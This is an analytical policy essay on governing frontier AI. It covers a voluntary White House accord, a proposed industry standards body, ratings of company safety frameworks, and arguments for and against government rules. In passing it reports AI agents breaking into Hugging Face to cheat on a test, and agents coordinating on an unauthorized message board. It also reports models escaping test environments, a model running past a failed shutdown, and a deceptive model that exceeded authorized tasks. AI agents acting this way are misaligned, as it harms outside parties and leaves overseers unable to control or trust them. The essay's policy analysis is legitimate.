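- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
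- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish anything. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public would learn of a failed audit only if the company or a leaker disclosed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing.

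The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text in which the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are adequate.

On paper, the Accord is weaker than the earlier promises in some respects. It lacks the public reporting in the 2023 commitments and the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments. But it adds the outside auditor and the board committee, which could be more useful than a promise to stop that nobody checks. Amodei called the Accord "a start". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text leaves legislation for later, saying only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

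On December 3, officials and the signers agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. These are the first parts of the Accord that an outsider could check, at least if the companies name their auditors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the four officials who lead the White House's AI task force, so he should be well placed to notice a missed deadline. He has not said that he would treat one as deception.

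New voluntary texts keep appearing, including the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. On December 4 King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attending. One principle is that developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system.

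### A FINRA for AI

American stockbrokers have a much stricter form of self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, and watches the markets for manipulation. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA's members fund it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

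Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on July 14, 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use a regularly updated set of tests to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

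The testing body Hassabis proposed would initially design its evaluations with the developers, but later build its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to do well on them. It would therefore need staff as skilled as the developers' own, and Hassabis expected its funding to be "substantial".

The proposal quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, also report praise from Altman and Musk. They write that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Amodei wanted a stronger regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*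 (2026) contrasts Hassabis's "FINRA for AI" with Amodei's "FAA for AI", a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, also objected to the FINRA model, but from the opposite position to Amodei's.

Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, but the federal part of the plan stalled. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The three companies went ahead alone, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the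 Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents, support outside groups that test models before release, and define what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice. Those are useful jobs, and the Accord in particular badly needs someone to define its terms. The working group has not settled whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members want it to because they think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

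But SAFA would lack the two things that give FINRA its power. Brokers can't do business without FINRA, whereas nobody would need SAFA's approval to release a model. FINRA also answers to a regulator that can overrule it, while SAFA, as planned, would answer to the companies that created it. Big corporate customers could partly make up for this by refusing to buy models that SAFA's auditors had not passed, but none has publicly promised to. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

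Joint standards may also violate antitrust law if competitors agree to slow down or withhold products. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A standards body would have a stronger defense if Congress authorized it or a federal agency closely supervised it, so the companies would benefit from the government supervision that SAFA currently lacks.

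### Ratings of the promises

The SaferAI study of December 2025 is the most detailed assessment of what the companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked every score for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

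The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on broader evidence in its AI Safety Index, including what they do as well as what they write. The highest overall grade in December 2025 was a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The table shows how the companies that later signed the Accord did in both assessments.

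| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Their score for its commitment to halt | AI Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | C |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 25% or less | not graded |

The frameworks scored low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. They also rated only documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework would outscore a careful one with a short framework. That may explain why Meta slightly outscored Google DeepMind here but did worse in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

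A company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where copying would bring a company to 75% but the median was 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies had nothing on internal audit. The companies have little excuse for this, since appointing a risk officer requires no new science. They have a better excuse in risk analysis, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks. Even the best provisions combined would score only 39% there. The Accord's internal team and board committee would fill part of the governance gap if the companies set them up properly.

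Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The companies faced no penalty for this.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, used a detailed scoring sheet to rate the sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies got zero.

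A zero in that study means that a company disclosed nothing relevant. Some of the eleven may have had excellent security that they preferred not to describe, but an outsider can't tell them from companies that did nothing. This is a serious weakness in any promise that doesn't require companies to show how they are keeping it. The Accord, three years later, has the same weakness.

### Broken and weakened promises

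In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following May, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul.

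xAI's record is worse. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The company also released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. Stelling and colleagues can't say why xAI dropped the thresholds, but the timing looks bad.

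Anthropic made the most important change. In its first framework, in 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, about two months after its framework got the highest score in the SaferAI study, it adopted a new version without that promise. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its executives argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. That may well be true, but competitors were just as likely to carry on in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

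A company should be able to revise its framework, since some of the 2023 thresholds were guesses. Anthropic at least made its change openly. But Stelling and colleagues note that companies often don't publish a list of changes with the reasons for them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves the framework or weakens it. A company is also most likely to revise a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs the promise.

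### Restraint

Companies have also held back products when no law required it. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. Fladgate reports that the decision prompted Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson to call AI executives to the White House, where they signed the Accord.

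The decision is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a launch during fierce competition and while trying to raise money. But the flaws would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, who would not want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, having disclosed the same month that its agents had gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. The delay was short too, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model that its customers loved but that put everyone else in danger.

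Anthropic gave up potential sales in April when it restricted Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that many customers would have paid for it. In November the company also delayed its next large training run. But one company's restraint can achieve little. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse, and two recent graduates built and published a copy in that time.

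It is also getting harder to tell whether a company is limiting itself voluntarily or doing what the government asked. Eastland and Cook report that OpenAI made significant changes to a model called Sol at the government's request before releasing it, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic considered the government's demands that summer excessive. If officials had kept those requests private, the changes might have looked like self-regulation.

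A company can be careful about releases and still have accidents earlier in development. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments. That month an automated shutdown system also failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Nine months earlier, in the section of the SaferAI ratings on treating risks, the companies had scored lowest on measures against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%.

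### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters, but the association didn't punish members that failed to follow them.

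Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies, adjusting for plant size and type of chemical business. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work.

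Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that, from 1988 to 2001, plants in the program released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. But in a companion study they found that the program cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. The most likely explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If AI follows the same pattern, voluntary promises should do more to prevent AI agents from damaging customers' systems than to prevent criminals from using a model to harm strangers.

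The nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that operates a reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard account of INPO, describes how its president revealed the grades to the assembled chief executives once a year, so each knew whose plant was worst.

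Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the utility's management in a letter to its board, and the top executives soon left. The industry's insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. INPO could do a lot by persuasion because everyone knew that the regulator and the insurer could impose harsher penalties.

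American reactors became much more reliable in the two decades after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded. Nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed, because every plant joined and the federal regulator tightened its rules over the same years. Even so, most scholars of self-regulation treat INPO as one of the best examples.

INPO doesn't publish its plant grades, but rival executives and the insurer learn of bad ones, and the regulator can read the inspection reports. Several parties outside the company can therefore act on the results. The Accord doesn't require publication, and only the company's own board has to see the auditor's report. SAFA could come closer to INPO if it inspected its members, shared the results among them, and passed the worst ones to an agency with the power to stop a release. No American agency has a clear general power to stop AI releases.

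Rees's title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere. AI executives have some of the same fear, because the Hugging Face breach led to calls to regulate every developer, not just OpenAI. But the utilities of the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work from their customers' bills. An AI company that holds back a model for three months may lose customers to a competitor, a risk those utilities didn't face when they shut a reactor for repairs.

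## The case for government rules

A company that delays a model out of caution may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This is one of six premises in the usual case for binding government rules on frontier AI:

1. Frontier models can gravely harm people outside the company that builds them.
2. The company bears only part of the cost of that harm, so it takes too little care.
3. Competition punishes a company that slows down alone.
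4. Outsiders can't see the risks unless the law compels disclosure.
5. How much risk the public should bear is for the public to decide.
6. Government can do better than the present arrangement.

Economists use versions of the first two claims to justify pollution rules, and those claims would support some rules for AI even if only one company built it. Competition helps explain why executives may fail to be careful even when they want to be. But the case also needs the claim about government, because a regulator can make a badly working market worse.

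### Harm to people outside the company

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest evidence that a model can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. It resulted from a hacking test in which OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it does for its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that should have stayed offline reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that was mainly responsible.

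An independent investigation by METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People first thought that one or two agents had carried out the attack. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board had never been solved by any of its models, and that the agents rarely gave up. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

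In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A skeptic can fairly answer that this is a forecast, and that the actual incident was a limited break-in by models with reduced safeguards, during a test that asked them to hack something else. The incident doesn't show that a model can help start a pandemic, or that the products OpenAI sells would behave the same way.

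The incident proves something more limited but still important. The agents attacked a company that had never agreed to take part in the test, no human directed them to do it, and the developer's controls failed to stop them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, but a government has reason to act even if it doesn't accept Amodei's forecast, because even a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion.

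The evidence of danger is weaker for biological weapons than for AI hacking. Developers added safeguards against biological risks in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger through testing, so the case for rules in this area rests more on precaution.

### Who pays for the damage

The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, because OpenAI alone chose to run the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could remove a 1% chance of a $20 billion accident by spending $50 million on better containment. The precaution would prevent $200 million of damage on average, so it is well worth buying. But if the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of any damage, it would save just $20 million on average and so lose money on the precaution, even though nobody at the company wants an accident.

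Companies bear some of the harm they cause. They can lose customers and staff, and victims can sue them, although victims can't collect more than the company has. Executives would also suffer in a large enough disaster. But an executive who accepts a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in return for an enormous fortune imposes the same risk on everyone else, most of whom would get none of the money.

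The more difficult objection is that much of the benefit of AI also goes to outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the American economy since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If AI is similar, a developer that delays a useful model harms many people whose losses don't appear in its accounts. Companies might therefore develop AI too slowly as well as too carelessly.

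Containment in the example is still a good investment, because the model's benefits don't reduce the cost of the accident. But if containment also delays the model, and the delay costs the public $300 million in lost benefits, the developer would be right to skip it, though for the wrong reason. The externality argument is therefore strongest for precautions that take little time, such as protecting model weights from theft and isolating dangerous tests. It supports a general slowdown only if the extra time prevents more harm than the delay causes.

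### The race between companies

Game theorists use a simple game called the prisoner's dilemma to show how competition can lead companies to take risks that none of them wants. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to develop an AI model carefully or rush. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 1. The table shows one company's payoffs, and the last row shows its payoffs from rushing under a law that makes any company that rushes pay 2 toward the damage.

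| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |
| Rush and pay 2 for damage | 2 | −1 |

Without the law, the company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

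If a company that rushes has to pay a charge of 2, being careful is the better choice in both columns and the dilemma disappears. The charge can be less than the damage, but it has to be more than the 1 a company gains by rushing, and companies that rush have to be likely to pay it. If regulators catch only half of them, a charge of 2 costs an average of 1, which cancels the gain from rushing but doesn't make caution more profitable.

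This is also why a chief executive can sincerely ask for a law against something their own company is doing. Stopping alone would move the company from 1 to 0, while a law that stopped both companies would move it from 1 to 3.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first circulated in 2013. In it, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team dislikes losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

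Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and one leads by 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the team that is behind considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it will give up safety as long as that gives it some chance of winning without one. To stay ahead, the leader then has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or below, it can be completely safe. A bigger lead also lets the leader keep a higher safety level.

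In this model everyone suffers from a disaster, including the team that causes it, but teams still take terrible risks if they hate losing enough. Making companies pay for damage may therefore not be enough if their leaders believe that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities. Rules that reveal how close each company is to a breakthrough could make a race worse, so it would be better to make companies publish their safety practices.

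The obvious weakness of both models is that they assume the companies compete only once. Companies release models every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose the two companies in the table both start out careful, and each will rush forever once the other has rushed. A company that rushes gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by staying careful if the chance of another round after each one is at least one in three. But this threat of retaliation only works if each company can see what the other did. It also fails if they expect a final round, for instance because the first company to automate AI research might leave the others permanently behind.

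Companies can also make caution profitable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A careful company in the table would have no reason to rush if a good reputation were worth an extra 2 to it. The effect is probably real, but it works best for practices that recruits can see and care about, and Amodei still wants legislation.

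His company tested this premise when it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

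Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day despite the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't fit the claim that competition punishes caution, but one day's share price is poor evidence either way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and that Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released its autumn products on schedule, so the delay has not yet left it without new products to sell.

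The delay may not achieve much either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but didn't stop its research. It is therefore better evidence against this kind of delay than against acting alone.

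Lifland estimates that requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar figure for superintelligence, but it uses the same AI Futures Project model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, and Lifland thinks even this would produce a delay of two to four weeks if it continued. A company can therefore do more alone by choosing a better kind of delay, but a voluntary wait still lasts only as long as the company can tolerate falling behind its competitors.

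Many people inside the industry want help with this problem. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,300 eventually signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see a problem their employers can't solve separately, but it doesn't show that they agree on a solution.

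An American law could end the dilemma among American companies but not the one between countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". That view corresponds to an enmity of 1, the most dangerous setting in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues.

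Bessent's objection is strong against a long unilateral pause but much weaker against rules that cause a delay of a few weeks. This is because Amodei puts the American lead at up to 6 to 12 months, and stronger security would make it harder for China to steal American models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and therefore wants an agreement with China.

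Such an agreement would need some way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles for Cold War arms control treaties, but a data center training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

### What outsiders can see

In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day, about eight weeks after its team first noticed the activity. It published a full technical report on August 26. People outside the company could not have known about the problem in June, when it would have been easier to fix.

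But the leaders who handled the first security alert in early July didn't know about the message board either. A law requiring OpenAI to report serious incidents would have done little good at that point, because nobody in charge had recognized one. To catch this kind of problem, a law would have to make companies monitor their models properly or let outsiders inspect them.

Companies in other industries have hidden risks they understood well. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a 2025 draft report in which a California working group cited the tobacco and energy industries' attempts to undermine evidence of harm as a warning for AI. The group argued that outside risk assessments could have given officials the evidence they needed.

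AI companies have been more open than tobacco companies were. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and several developers publish long reports on their models' dangers. Economic theory also gives a reason to expect companies to be open without a law requiring it. If a company can cheaply prove that its product is safe, the safest company will do so, then the next safest, until customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

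This theory only works if customers draw the right conclusion from silence, and they often don't. In a laboratory experiment published by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in 2021, participants often withheld bad scores, and their partners underestimated how bad those scores were. AI companies also can't cheaply prove that a model is safe, and the customers who might punish silence aren't the main potential victims.

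When openness is voluntary, outsiders also cannot check much of what companies tell them. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the new run begin. The company is probably telling the truth, since a false statement in its prospectus could get it into legal trouble, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

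Even when disclosure is compulsory, a company can write one document for the regulator and another for itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic has already done this by writing a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a determined company would find them difficult to game. Disclosure rules are therefore much more useful if outsiders can check the documents against what happens inside the company.

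### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even perfect information about a model would not settle whether to release it. If experts agreed that it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and would also speed up the search for new medicines, people could still reasonably disagree about whether the risk was worth taking. The companies have no special expertise in making that judgment, and they have a large financial interest in the decision.

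In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies this argument to Amodei. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but questions whether the industry should police itself, and he wants to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

Choosing whether to use AI doesn't give people a say in the risks its developers take. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes hasn't agreed to let its developer run dangerous tests, and people who never use one can still be harmed. A better objection to government rules than consumer choice is that most people know little about frontier models and may support rules only until they learn the rules' drawbacks.

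Polls give some idea of whether people want the government to regulate AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% worried more that it would not go far enough, and 21% that it would go too far. That question is closer to policy than whether AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC found that most Americans think it is, but that finding doesn't show what they would give up to slow it down.

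A spring 2025 poll found strong support for AI rules even if they slow development. The poll, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose speed.

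But the tradeoff in that question was abstract, because respondents didn't have to accept a lower income or a Chinese lead in AI. In the same survey, about eight in ten said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead, and the survey doesn't show which they would give up first.

Two 2024 polls on a California AI safety bill show how much the description of costs can matter. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 59% of Californians in support and 20% opposed that July. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% opposed after telling respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might take jobs out of the state. This wording was clearly slanted, and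 the polls differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning costs. But they suggest that support for a particular bill could fall quickly once opponents advertise against it.

The polls are good evidence that most Americans want some rules, but Congress can't work out from them which rules to pass. Elected representatives have to make that choice, preferably after hearing from people who understand the technology. Representatives may choose badly, but voters can remove them, which they can't do to the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI.

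### Whether government would do better

In the same Pew survey, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The first five premises don't resolve the doubts about government, since a regulator could recognize every problem and still write rules that did more harm than good.

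In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. One reason came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that officials usually lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs. Another was the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British technology scholar David Collingridge. Society can control a technology most easily when it is new, but by the time its effects are clear, control is much harder.

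In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly how, or which tests and safeguards would work. Amodei feared that detailed laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks. He therefore wanted companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write better rules later.

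By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come, mainly because of what Mythos had shown about cybersecurity. He wanted compulsory outside testing and an FAA-style power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. They may be right about the company's interests, but Amodei's reasons can be judged separately. The evidence on hacking had become much stronger since 2024. The evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had strengthened less, and even in June he wrote only that these risks "may" follow soon.

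Hayek's objection still has force, because officials know less about frontier models than the people who build them. But requiring companies to report break-ins takes far less knowledge than deciding which models are safe to release. Lifland expects release decisions to be contested and sees "many huge problems" with giving government the power to make them. He still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest.

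Government also has powers that even the most expert company lacks. It can bind all American developers at once, allow them to coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and negotiate with China. Ending the race requires these powers, so the case for government is stronger on that problem than on the technical evaluation of models.

The history of car safety gives some reason for optimism about government rules. Charles Kahane, of the federal agency that regulates car safety, estimated in 2015 that safety technologies such as seat belts and airbags had saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Manufacturers introduced some of these technologies before the government required them, so federal standards don't account for all of the lives saved. But the standards brought the same protection to every new car, including those from manufacturers that would have preferred to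 save the money.

Car regulators, though, had plenty of data on which designs worked, because tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year. Frontier AI has produced only a few serious incidents, and nobody wants to learn from thousands of disasters. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that research could easily take decades to produce mature methods of managing these risks. He suggested that companies instead adopt rough methods early and keep revising them, and that policymakers encourage this. A regulator could likewise start with simple rules and change them as evidence came in, but statutes are much harder to revise than company policies.

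The government is already intervening without such a system. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively allowing their release "with few rules or transparency". Export controls on Mythos and Fable led Anthropic to suspend both models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials can already do much of this without a statute, and companies have no clear standard to meet. Opponents of regulation could take this as a warning about how officials use power over AI, but a law that set out the grounds for a restriction, a deadline and a right of appeal would improve the current situation even if it gave the government no new power to block models.

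Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favor "low-regret" policies, which have little downside if the risks prove overblown. Reporting requirements and better government testing would probably qualify. A power to stop releases would be harder to justify on that basis, because officials could wrongly keep a valuable model from the public for months.

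## The case for leaving development to companies

People who oppose new government rules for frontier AI give a lot of weight to the worry that if an official wrongly holds back a model for three months, hardly anyone will notice the harm. They usually also argue that officials will always be behind, because the companies know how to make their models safe and what they know changes from month to month. In their view, rules written now will fix the wrong methods in place, and slower American development will help China. They also say new rules will add little, because companies already have commercial reasons to build reliable systems and are already subject to general law.

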